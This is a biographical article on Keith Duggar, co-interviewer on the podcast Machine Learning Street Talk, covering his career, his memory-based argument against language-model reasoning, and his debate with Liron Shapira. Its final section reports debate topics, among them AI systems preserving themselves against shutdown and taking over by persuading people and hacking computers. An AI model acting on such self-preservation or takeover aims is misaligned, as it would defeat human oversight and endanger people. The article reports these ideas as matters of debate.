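# Keith Duggar: MIT training, career and work on Machine Learning Street Talk

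## Education at MIT and work before the podcast

Keith Duggar is a co-interviewer on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast and YouTube channel of long technical conversations about artificial intelligence. MLST has published since 24 April 2020, and Duggar joined in its first year. Tim Scarfe, who holds a PhD, runs the show, and Yannic Kilcher was a regular third interviewer in the early years. Both also had their own YouTube channels. Kilcher's carried his name, and Scarfe's was called Machine Learning Dojo. MLST was described early on as "quite a technical podcast" that would interview people who write machine-learning papers.

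Machine Learning Street Talk's description of itself on Apple Podcasts calls Duggar an "MIT Doctor of Philosophy", meaning that Duggar has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Doctor of Philosophy, or PhD, is the name of the research doctorate in most academic fields, so the title doesn't show that Duggar studied philosophy, even though the same text lists philosophy of mind among the show's subjects. The description doesn't include the field, year, thesis title or adviser.

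A thesis record would probably settle all of that, but web searches found no thesis by Duggar. Searches also found no paper that is clearly his on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, or in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. This is only a weak reason for doubt, since many people publish little after finishing a doctorate, and much engineering and science research appears in neither database.

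The source for Duggar's MIT training is the show itself, rather than an MIT record, which would be the best evidence, or a first-hand account from Duggar, which would be the next best. The sentence about MIT also appears on the hosting page of Machine Learning Street Talk, above episodes as recent as May 2026, and in podcast directories, but these are copies of one statement and shouldn't count as independent sources.

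The show's use of titles gives some further support for Duggar's doctorate. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence*, published on 8 November 2020, list the speakers as "Dr. Tim Scarfe, Dr. Keith Duggar, Yannic Kilcher and Connor Leahy". Leahy was the guest. The notes therefore used "Dr." for Duggar in the show's first year, but not for everyone. By February 2022, when the show interviewed the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the notes also had "Dr." before Kilcher's name. Duggar seems to use the title himself, since the LinkedIn profile that the show links to has "dr" in its address. None of this is evidence about MIT in particular, but it makes it less likely that the doctorate is just podcast promotion. The claim is reasonable to accept, though the field of the doctorate remains unconfirmed.

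Duggar's career before 2020 is much harder to establish. The most promising lead is that same November 2020 episode, whose notes list a chapter called "Academia and doing a Ph.D" at 12 minutes 49 seconds and, three minutes later, a 79-second chapter called "From academia to wall street". The next chapter covers "quants", the analysts who trade with mathematical and statistical models, and tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. The speakers discuss markets for most of the next 20 minutes, covering why past results don't guarantee future ones, whether social media posts can signal a profitable trade, and whether anyone can predict the stock market.

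The notes don't show that this is Duggar describing a move from MIT into finance. They don't name anyone for the Wall Street chapter, and with four people in the conversation, it could be the story of any of them or a general remark about where people with doctorates go to work. Two later chapters do carry names, a postscript by Scarfe on predicting markets and Leahy's view of them. Those names don't identify who was speaking in the Wall Street chapter, since someone can have opinions about quants without having worked as one.

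Beyond that lead, web searches turn up no employer, job title or employment dates for Duggar before the podcast. They also show no job alongside the show, so it isn't clear whether MLST has been Duggar's main occupation or a side project. Without a date for the doctorate, the time between leaving MIT and first appearing on the show in 2020 could be a couple of years or a couple of decades.

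## From guest to co-host, and the role today

Duggar was a guest on MLST's first episode, *Exploring Open-Ended Algorithms* (2020). The episode's notes credit the new channel to "three YouTubers": Scarfe, Kilcher and Connor Shorten, who ran a channel called Henry AI Labs. They list Duggar as one of four "special guests", with Mathew Salvaris, Eric Craeymeersch and Dmitri Soshnikov. The 73-minute episode, from April 2020, was about POET, an algorithm that generates harder and harder learning environments along with solutions to them.

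The notes include a YouTube link for each founder and a LinkedIn link for each guest, but no information on who the guests were or why the founders invited them. Web searches found no account of how Duggar and Scarfe met, so it isn't clear whether they were friends, colleagues or strangers at the time.

None of the other three guests became a regular. Craeymeersch returned about six weeks later in an episode taken from Scarfe's own channel. Salvaris sat in as an interviewer twice in spring 2021. Soshnikov doesn't appear again in the notes on MLST's hosting page, which run to June 2022.

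### Becoming a regular in 2020

The founders hosted MLST for its first few months. It released 14 more episodes between 2 May and 17 July 2020, and Duggar's name does not appear in the notes to any of them. The notes to seven of these episodes list the interviewers, who are always Scarfe, Kilcher and Shorten. The notes to the other seven mostly just use "we", so Duggar could have taken part in one of those uncredited, though there is no sign that he did.

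MLST then released nothing for about seven weeks. It returned on 7 September with an episode about the British government's handling of school exam grades, featuring Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher. Nine days later Scarfe and Duggar did an episode by themselves. That episode is the best evidence of Duggar's new role, because he can hardly have been a guest when there was nobody to interview.

Four of Duggar's first five episodes that autumn had no outside guest, and the regulars discussed topics such as exam grades, the theory of computation and a book chapter on education. The exception was a conversation on 25 September with Sachin Kundu, a software engineer at Microsoft. In October Duggar was on the panels that interviewed Abhishek Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and the philosopher Rebecca Roache. On 13 December Scarfe, Duggar and Connor Leahy interviewed Karl Friston,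 one of the world's best-known neuroscientists. Leahy had been a guest five weeks before.

MLST's hosting page lists 19 episodes between 7 September and 13 December, and Duggar's name appears in the notes to 12 of them. Metacast, a podcast directory, has a shorter list with Duggar in 11 of 18 episodes, but it omits the 6 October episode with Gupta, in which he took part. By either count, Duggar was in a little over 60% of the episodes. He was also on the panel for the next two, on 20 and 27 December.

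Scarfe was in all 19 episodes and Kilcher in 15. Every episode had either Kilcher or Duggar beside Scarfe, and eight had both. Alex Stenlake joined the panel five times and Sayak Paul four, which made Duggar the third most frequent member of a pool of interviewers centred on Scarfe. MLST doesn't seem to have announced that Duggar had become a co-host. The episode notes list his name but never introduce him as a new co-host.

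Besides asking questions, Duggar gave a postscript on quantum matters at the end of the 20 November 2020 episode. A January 2021 episode on Bayesian statistics opens with five minutes of Duggar's "philisophical ramblings" (the phrase and spelling are from the notes). In July 2021, Duggar and Scarfe moderated a panel of three outside experts, with Duggar's name listed first.

Duggar's episodes are harder to count after 2020, because MLST mostly stopped listing its interviewers. Its notes name him in 12 of the 42 episodes from January 2021 to 16 June 2022, and one of those 12 mentions him only for a comic sketch. Most of the other 30 sets of notes don't list any interviewers, so the apparent steep fall mainly reflects how the notes were written.

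It is fairer to count only the episodes whose notes list a panel. There are eight of these from July 2021 to June 2022. Duggar is in all eight, Scarfe in seven and Kilcher in two. The one without Scarfe is a September 2021 interview with Jeff Hawkins, who had just published a book on how the brain works, and its notes list Duggar and Leahy as the panel. Eight episodes is a small sample, and MLST may have been more likely to list a panel when there was more than one interviewer, but there is no sign here that Duggar was becoming less involved before the middle of 2022.

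### The departures of Shorten and Kilcher

Shorten was the first to leave. He last appears in the notes for the 24 June 2020 episode, an interview with Facebook researchers about translating code between programming languages. The three remaining episodes before the summer break don't list interviewers, so he may have stayed until mid-July. He had left by September, when Duggar became a regular.

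Duggar may have replaced Shorten, as the timing fits, but his arrival could also have been a separate decision. Neither Shorten nor anyone else on the show seems to have explained Shorten's departure. Shorten now hosts a podcast for Weaviate, a database company. Weaviate's page for the podcast doesn't mention MLST.

Kilcher's departure was more gradual. In an interview with DagsHub, a machine-learning software company, Kilcher recalled that "we also started the machine learning street talk" around the time of first appearing on camera. Kilcher was in most episodes in 2020 and fewer in 2021. The last episode listed with Kilcher as an interviewer in the hosting page's notes is the interview with Yoshua Bengio on 22 February 2022, which also had Scarfe and Duggar on the panel. The notes don't list a panel for every later episode, so Kilcher may have appeared again.

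The explanation may be work. Kilcher became chief technology officer (CTO) of DeepJudge, a startup that makes language software for legal documents, but continued to co-host MLST for a while. The show's notes from 19 May 2021 already include a chapter titled "Kilcher is in a startup", and Kilcher was still on panels nine months later. Weights & Biases' *AMA with Yannic Kilcher, ML & AI Content Creator*, an announcement for a question-and-answer session one November (it gives no year), also introduces Kilcher as both DeepJudge's CTO and a co-host of the show. The startup may have taken up more time later, but no statement from Kilcher or Scarfe confirms it.

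There is no evidence of a falling-out. Six days after the Bengio episode, MLST released a chat with Alexander Mattick, a leading member of Kilcher's community on the chat platform Discord, and reminded listeners that the show now had its own Discord server. This suggests the show was building an audience separate from Kilcher's while staying on friendly terms with him. Kilcher returned to the show in an episode released after GPT-4 came out, this time as Scarfe's interviewee.

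### Who runs the show, in its own words

MLST has changed the text about its management at least twice. Duggar is in every version below, but in a different position.

| Wording of the show description | When it was in use |
|---|---|
| "managed by" Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar | No date; probably between late 2020 and spring 2021 |
| "run by" Scarfe and Duggar, with "regular appearances" from Kilcher | June 2022 |
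| "run by" Scarfe, with "regular appearances" from Duggar | By July 2024, and still in September 2026 |

These dates are uncertain because a podcast directory can show an old description for years. The first description, from the Machine Learning Street Talk page on the podcast app Pocket Casts, is undated. Like the November 2020 episode notes, it uses "Dr." for Scarfe and Duggar but not for Kilcher. The notes follow that pattern as late as February 2021, but a chapter in May is about "Dr Kilcher's PhD hat", and the panel list that August gives Kilcher the title. The first description was therefore probably written after September 2020, when Duggar became a regular, and before the summer of 2021.

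The second wording appears at the top of the hosting page, above a list of episodes that ends on 16 June 2022. MLST was releasing an episode every week or two then, so this copy of the page must date from about that time, though MLST could have written the text months earlier.

The third was in place by 27 July 2024, the date of a stored copy of Machine Learning Street Talk's Metacast page. It also appears in a June 2025 copy of the show's own hosting page and a September 2026 copy of its Apple Podcasts entry. So Duggar went from running the show with Scarfe to making "regular appearances" at some point between June 2022 and July 2024.

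*Large Street Talk Models*, a post on the community website MetaFilter from 16 June 2023, describes MLST as a podcast run by Tim Scarfe and doesn't mention Duggar. The person who posted it may have been reading an updated description, or may just have named the host they heard most. The post is therefore weak evidence against the idea that Duggar stepped back only when Scarfe set up a company in 2024.

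There are two reasons to doubt that Duggar's demotion was as dramatic as the three descriptions suggest. In order, they describe him as one of three managers, one of two people in charge, and a frequent visitor.

First, Scarfe seems to have been in charge all along. Scarfe was in every autumn 2020 episode. In January 2021, probably while the "managed by" text was still up, the notes to an interview with the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley included a chapter on how Scarfe applies Stanley's ideas "and why he runs MLST". If Scarfe already ran the show then, the latest description may just describe an old arrangement more accurately.

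Second, MLST uses "regular appearances" loosely, so the phrase is a poor guide to how often someone was on the show. In June 2022 it used the phrase for Kilcher, though the notes for the previous 14 episodes hadn't listed him on a panel. He may still have been in some of those episodes, since most of the notes don't list a panel.

Still, the interviewing line-up probably did change somewhat. In 2021 and 2022, episode notes that gave a line-up nearly always listed at least two interviewers. The November 2023 notes for an episode with the mathematician Lancelot Da Costa list only one, "Interviewer: Dr. Tim Scarfe". In an episode list saved in May 2026, the entry for Robert Lange of the company Sakana AI describes him as joining "Tim" and doesn't mention Duggar. Lange had also been a guest in July 2020, before Duggar was a regular. Two episodes can't establish how often Scarfe interviews alone,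 but they show that the show no longer depends on a second interviewer.

### The position in late 2026

The most recent outside account is YesPress' company profile *Machine Learning Street Talk* (9 October 2026). It describes MLST as a London-based media company that Scarfe leads, with Duggar as "regular co-interviewer". That matches the current show description and may well come from it. The profile reports about 220,000 YouTube subscribers.

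The profile also covers several episodes from September and early October 2026, including interviews with Shawn Wen of the voice-software company PolyAI, Leonardo de Moura on checking computer proofs, and Ming-Yu Liu of the chipmaker Nvidia. It doesn't identify the interviewer for any of them. It is therefore good evidence that Duggar is still part of MLST, but not of how many episodes Duggar does now.

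Duggar's other regular duty is to the show's paying members. MLST's notes first link to Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription, in September 2021. According to a YesPress profile, members get extended episodes, ad-free videos, a private Discord server, and 90-minute calls with Scarfe and Duggar every two weeks. An April 2024 copy of the show's notes confirms most of these benefits, including "biweekly calls", but doesn't list who takes part. Web searches didn't find the Patreon page itself, so the profile is the only source found for Duggar's part in the calls. If the profile is right, the calls are a steadier commitment than "regular appearances" would suggest, because they don't depend on who is being interviewed that week.

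Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, was sponsoring MLST by January 2022. Scarfe and Duggar interviewed its chief executive, Lukas Biewald, that June and noted that the company hadn't paid for the interview. In April 2024 the show was, according to its notes, "entirely funded from Patreon donations right now" and inviting new sponsors to get in touch. Sponsors were back by October 2024, when the notes included a recruitment message for the research lab Tufa Labs. YesPress found that PolyAI and Nvidia had paid for or partnered on the autumn 2026 interviews with their own staff.

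It isn't clear who owns MLST. YesPress reports that a UK limited company with the show's name was formed in May 2024, four years after the first episode, and that Scarfe is its director. Web searches found no entry for it in Companies House, the UK company register. Even if the report is correct, it doesn't establish who owns the company, because a director need not own shares and the YesPress profile doesn't list the shareholders. Scarfe may own all of it, or Duggar may have a share. There is also no public information on whether MLST pays Duggar.

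## What Duggar argues on the show

Duggar's best-documented argument is that language models, unlike an idealised computer, lack memory that can grow with the problem. The clearest record of this view is from September and October 2024, when he discussed OpenAI's o1 model with Scarfe and then defended his position on another podcast. The underlying theory had come up on MLST four years earlier.

Web searches found no transcripts of these conversations. The written record is mostly episode notes with chapter titles and times. These show what the speakers discussed and for how long, but rarely who held which view.

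### Computation and model selection

*Computation, Bayesian Model Selection, Interactive Articles*, a 74-minute episode of Machine Learning Street Talk published on 22 September 2020, is a conversation between Duggar, Scarfe and Alex Stenlake. They discussed context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that can build nested structures, such as a clause inside a clause. They then spent about twelve and a half minutes on the theory of computation, which studies what problems a machine can solve and what it needs to do so.

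Matching brackets is a standard textbook example of why memory matters. The task is to read a row of brackets from left to right and decide whether they all match, so that "(())" passes and "(()" fails. A machine that has only a fixed number of internal states and no additional memory is called a finite-state machine, or finite automaton.

Suppose the machine has four states. A row can begin with zero, one, two, three or four opening brackets, so at least two of these five beginnings must leave the machine in the same state. Say these are one bracket and four brackets. After one closing bracket, the machine must give the same answer for "()", which matches up, and "(((()", which doesn't, so it gets one wrong. A machine with a million states fails the same way on deeper nesting.

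A machine with unlimited memory can keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The row is correct if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. This short program works at any depth because the machine can always write down a bigger number.

The usual model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame define it as a finite set of states plus a tape that is infinite in one direction. At each step the machine reads one symbol on the tape, and a fixed rule determines which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right. The rule is a function δ: Q × Γ → Q × Γ × {−1, +1}, where Q is the set of states and Γ is the set of tape symbols. The number of states is fixed, so all the extra power comes from the tape.

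The notes on this part of the 2020 episode don't mention neural networks, so it's unclear whether Duggar was already applying the distinction to them.

The longest chapter, at 22 minutes, was on Bayesian model selection, a way of choosing between explanations of the same data. It compares how probable each model made the data, averaged over all the settings the model allows. For example, one model might be that a coin is fair, and another that it has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely before any tosses. If ten tosses give five heads, the fair-coin model gives that exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024 and the unknown-bias model gives it 1/2,772, so the data favour the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1. The unknown-bias model does worse because it put more of its probability on results that didn't happen. With nine heads, the probabilities are 1/1,024 and 1/110, and the data favour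 the unknown-bias model by about 9 to 1.

Duggar returned to Bayesian ideas in January 2021, in the monologue that opens the episode with the data scientist Connor Tann. According to the show's notes, the panel then discussed the history, practical uses and main computational difficulty of Bayesian methods with Tann. These methods rely on averages that are often too hard to calculate exactly, so people estimate them by random sampling. It is unclear from the notes whether Duggar was defending Bayesianism or criticising it.

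### From GPT-3 to o1

In autumn 2020 the show discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's new large language model, with the language researcher Walid Saba, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Connor Leahy. *Explorez tous les épisodes de Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST)*, on the podcast directory MyPodcastData, includes the notes to the 8 November conversation with Leahy. They list a 13-minute chapter titled "GPT-3, we have changed our minds" and later chapters on "emergent intelligence" and on whether prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for a model, is a new form of software development. Judging by these titles, some of the speakers had become more impressed with GPT-3, but Duggar may not have been one of them.

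Better evidence of Duggar's view comes from September 2024, when he and Scarfe recorded a conversation about OpenAI's o1-preview within days of its release. The model worked through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answered, and OpenAI had presented it as able to reason. Machine Learning Street Talk cut about an hour from the recording for the public version and put the full conversation on Patreon. The public version has eight minutes comparing neural networks with Turing machines and another eight on what reasoning is.

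The notes don't include Duggar's definition of reasoning, but Nutshell's *Exploring the Intricacies of Neural Networks and Reasoning in AI*, a machine-made summary that seems to be of the same recording, links reasoning to inferring knowledge and to "effective computation", meaning a step-by-step procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. The summary is unreliable about who was speaking. It credits several passages to Elon Musk, who wasn't in the conversation, and one to a "Walid Sabbagh", which is probably a garbled reference to Saba. If so, the hosts were still discussing his ideas four years later. The summary also mentions Duggar's early programming at MIT, so the recording may contain a first-hand account of it.

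The best evidence that Duggar himself applies the theory of computation to language models comes from Liron Shapira, who disagrees with him. Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast devoted to warning that AI may soon cause human extinction. He published a two-hour response to the o1 conversation on 18 September 2024 and a shorter follow-up on 25 September, then debated Duggar on 8 October. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* includes the notes to all three. According to Shapira, the debate began with whether "Keith's distinction between Turing Machines and Discrete Finite Automata" helps explain the limitations of current language models.

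### The argument about memory

The chapter titles and the standard theory point to an argument along these lines, though Duggar's own wording may differ:

1. Some problems, such as checking brackets nested to any depth, need memory that can grow with the input.
2. A language model has a fixed size and can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so its memory can't grow.
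3. A language model on its own is therefore a finite-state machine, and some inputs to these problems will always be too large for it.

The best reply is that this limit applies only to a model working alone. A finite-state machine that can read and write on an unlimited notepad can do whatever a Turing machine can. Schuurmans summarises this point in the title of a 2023 paper, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models Are Computationally Universal*, which is listed in the "computability" directory on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. "Universal" here means able to run any program that a Turing machine can. A classic proof shows that an idealised neural network can match a Turing machine without a separate notepad, but this is less useful as a reply because it requires numbers with unlimited precision.

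The limit also probably doesn't matter in practice. One chapter of the October debate is titled "Do We Need >1MB of Context?" A megabyte is about eight million bits, enough for a counter to reach a number with about 2.4 million digits. A machine with this much memory is still technically a finite-state machine, but it would fail only on a row of brackets far too long for anyone to write down.

Another chapter is about whether Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, is a Turing machine. Tao's brain is also finite, so if fixed memory ruled out reasoning, it would rule out human reasoning too. Tao can extend his memory with pen and paper, but a language model can do the same with a file.

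Duggar and Shapira then spent 15 minutes on factoring, or splitting a number into primes, as with 91 = 7 × 13. A short program can do this by trying one divisor after another, but the steps it needs increase very quickly as the number gets longer. A person can't factor a 100-digit number in their head, and a language model can't be expected to do it in a single pass either. This is a question of complexity, or how much time and memory a problem takes as it gets bigger. For real machines, complexity usually matters more than whether an infinite tape would help. Shapira had already spent nearly 17 minutes on complexity theory and AI in the September response.

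Shapira did concede a point, in a chapter called "Liron Concedes on a Point!" that begins five minutes into the discussion of whether language models are Turing machines. It is unclear from the notes what the point was, but the timing suggests it was part of Duggar's technical case.

A stronger version of the memory argument concerns training. A model with a notepad could in principle run any program, but training still has to produce a model that uses the notepad well. The debate has a nine-minute chapter on training language models with "Turing-complete" feedback, where "Turing-complete" describes systems that can do anything a Turing machine can. It isn't clear which of the two raised the idea. The training argument was a strong objection to the models of October 2024, which were still poor at long tasks that required them to use tools and keep track of their own work.

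This argument has much less force in late 2026. The theorem about finite-state machines still holds, but it is now a poor guide to what AI systems can do. Language models routinely write programs, run them, save notes and use the results. A model that can write and run a program to check brackets has little need to keep the count internally. Models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

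### The pillar puzzle

Duggar also tested the models directly. The o1 episode has about 20 minutes on a logic puzzle that o1-preview attempted, involving a pillar with four holes. In the notes to the October 2024 debate, Shapira credits the puzzle to Duggar and describes it as one "that LLMs can't solve yet". (LLM is short for large language model.)

The pillar problem appears to be a version of an old puzzle about four glasses on a turntable. Each of the pillar's four holes hides a switch that is either up or down. The solver reaches into any two holes, feels the switches and can change them. If all four switches match, the puzzle is over. Otherwise the pillar spins, and the solver loses track of which hole is which. The solver must find a procedure that always makes the switches match within a set number of steps, six according to the Nutshell summary.

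Five steps are enough:

1. Reach into two opposite holes and set both switches up.
2. Reach into two neighbouring holes and set both up. If the pillar still spins, exactly one switch is down.
3. Reach into two opposite holes. If one switch is down, set it up, which solves the puzzle. If both are up, set one down, which leaves two neighbouring switches down.
4. Reach into two neighbouring holes and flip both switches. If they were the same as each other, this solves the puzzle. If not, the two switches that are down are now opposite each other.
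5. Reach into two opposite holes and flip both.

The puzzle is hard because the solver never knows exactly how the switches are set and needs a plan that covers every possibility. But the puzzle has only four switches and five steps, so a small finite-state machine could carry out the whole procedure without unlimited memory. A model's failure is therefore evidence that it planned badly, not that it lacked a Turing machine's tape. Shapira may have made a similar objection, since one chapter of the debate is called "What Does the Pillar Problem Illustrate?"

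One puzzle is a small sample, even as evidence of bad planning. The claim that language models couldn't solve it dates from October 2024, and the best models of late 2026 can very likely solve a five-step puzzle. A correct answer now wouldn't prove much, though, because the puzzle has been online for two years and the solution may be in the training data.

The o1 conversation also seems to have included a more modest criticism. Shapira's September response has 13 minutes on a "Swiss cheese metaphor" for AI knowledge, which also appears in the Nutshell summary. The metaphor presumably means that a model's knowledge covers a wide area but has holes in unexpected places. Either Scarfe or Duggar could have come up with it. Because the criticism is about reliability, better models can make the holes smaller without proving it wrong.

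Web searches found no statement by Duggar about machine reasoning from 2025 or 2026. The latest one found is from October 2024, and he may have changed his mind since.

### AI doom

Duggar doubts that language models can reason, but he doesn't seem to dismiss AI doom. Shapira called their debate "Dr. Keith Duggar has a high P(doom)?!", using the slang for a person's estimate of the probability of AI doom, and promised that the number "might shock you". The two discussed Duggar's estimate for 11 minutes, but the notes in MyPodcastData don't include the figure.

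The title is reasonable evidence that Duggar didn't consider the risk negligible, even though it is partly advertising and ends in a question mark. Shapira would have had little reason to choose it if Duggar had considered the risk negligible.

Someone can consistently have a high P(doom) and a low opinion of the language models of 2024, because people may go on to build very different systems. The debate included nearly ten minutes on "The 100-Year View". Someone could also expect a disaster from people misusing fairly limited AI, without a machine that outthinks everyone. A two-minute chapter compares AI doom with nuclear extinction, but the notes don't show which dangers were behind Duggar's estimate.

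Most of the second half of the debate covered what Shapira calls the "doom train", the series of claims leading to the conclusion that AI will probably kill everyone. The longest chapter, at over 23 minutes, was on the orthogonality thesis. This thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. Shapira needs something like it to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would also be good.

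One objection is that a being with enough understanding would recognise what is right and act on it. Another is that, although any combination is possible in theory, an AI system gets its abilities and its goals from the same training, so they may be closely connected in practice. Duggar was probably the one challenging the thesis, given Shapira's general position, but he could have made either objection or a different one.

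They also discussed instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess both do better if nobody switches them off. Even if that is right, a system that tries to preserve itself may not be able to overpower people, which is the subject of the chapter "Is Intelligence Sufficient To Take Over?" Doubters point out that intelligence alone doesn't supply factories, money or allies. The usual reply is that a clever enough system could get them by persuading people and breaking into computers, and the next chapter is on "The Hackable Universe". Another chapter is about whether people could build only narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one job. That would avoid much of the danger, but only if developers were willing to stop there.

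MLST's general tone has often been sceptical of AI doom, and it is easy to confuse with Duggar's own views. The show published a commentary on the 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate about whether AI threatens human existence. According to its notes on Chartable, a podcast directory, claims of existential threats need "extraordinary evidence" before they can justify restrictions on research. In November 2024, about six weeks after Duggar's debate with Shapira, the show's notes described the AI researcher Nora Belrose's account of why the usual doom scenario "doesn't add up" as a "fascinating breakdown". Neither passage mentions Duggar, so they shouldn't count as his opinion, and they don't clearly state Scarfe's either.

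According to the notes to the o1 episode, both hosts think human oversight of AI applications is important. But someone can want people to check a model's work without having any particular view about extinction.

Leahy's concern about AI doom is easier to document. In November 2024 Shapira recommended *The Compendium*, by Leahy and colleagues, as a longer introduction to the case for that concern. Leahy's November 2020 conversation with Duggar, Scarfe and Kilcher covered alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and touched on wireheading, in which a system gets its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Web searches found no written account of Leahy answering Duggar on extinction, in that episode or any other.
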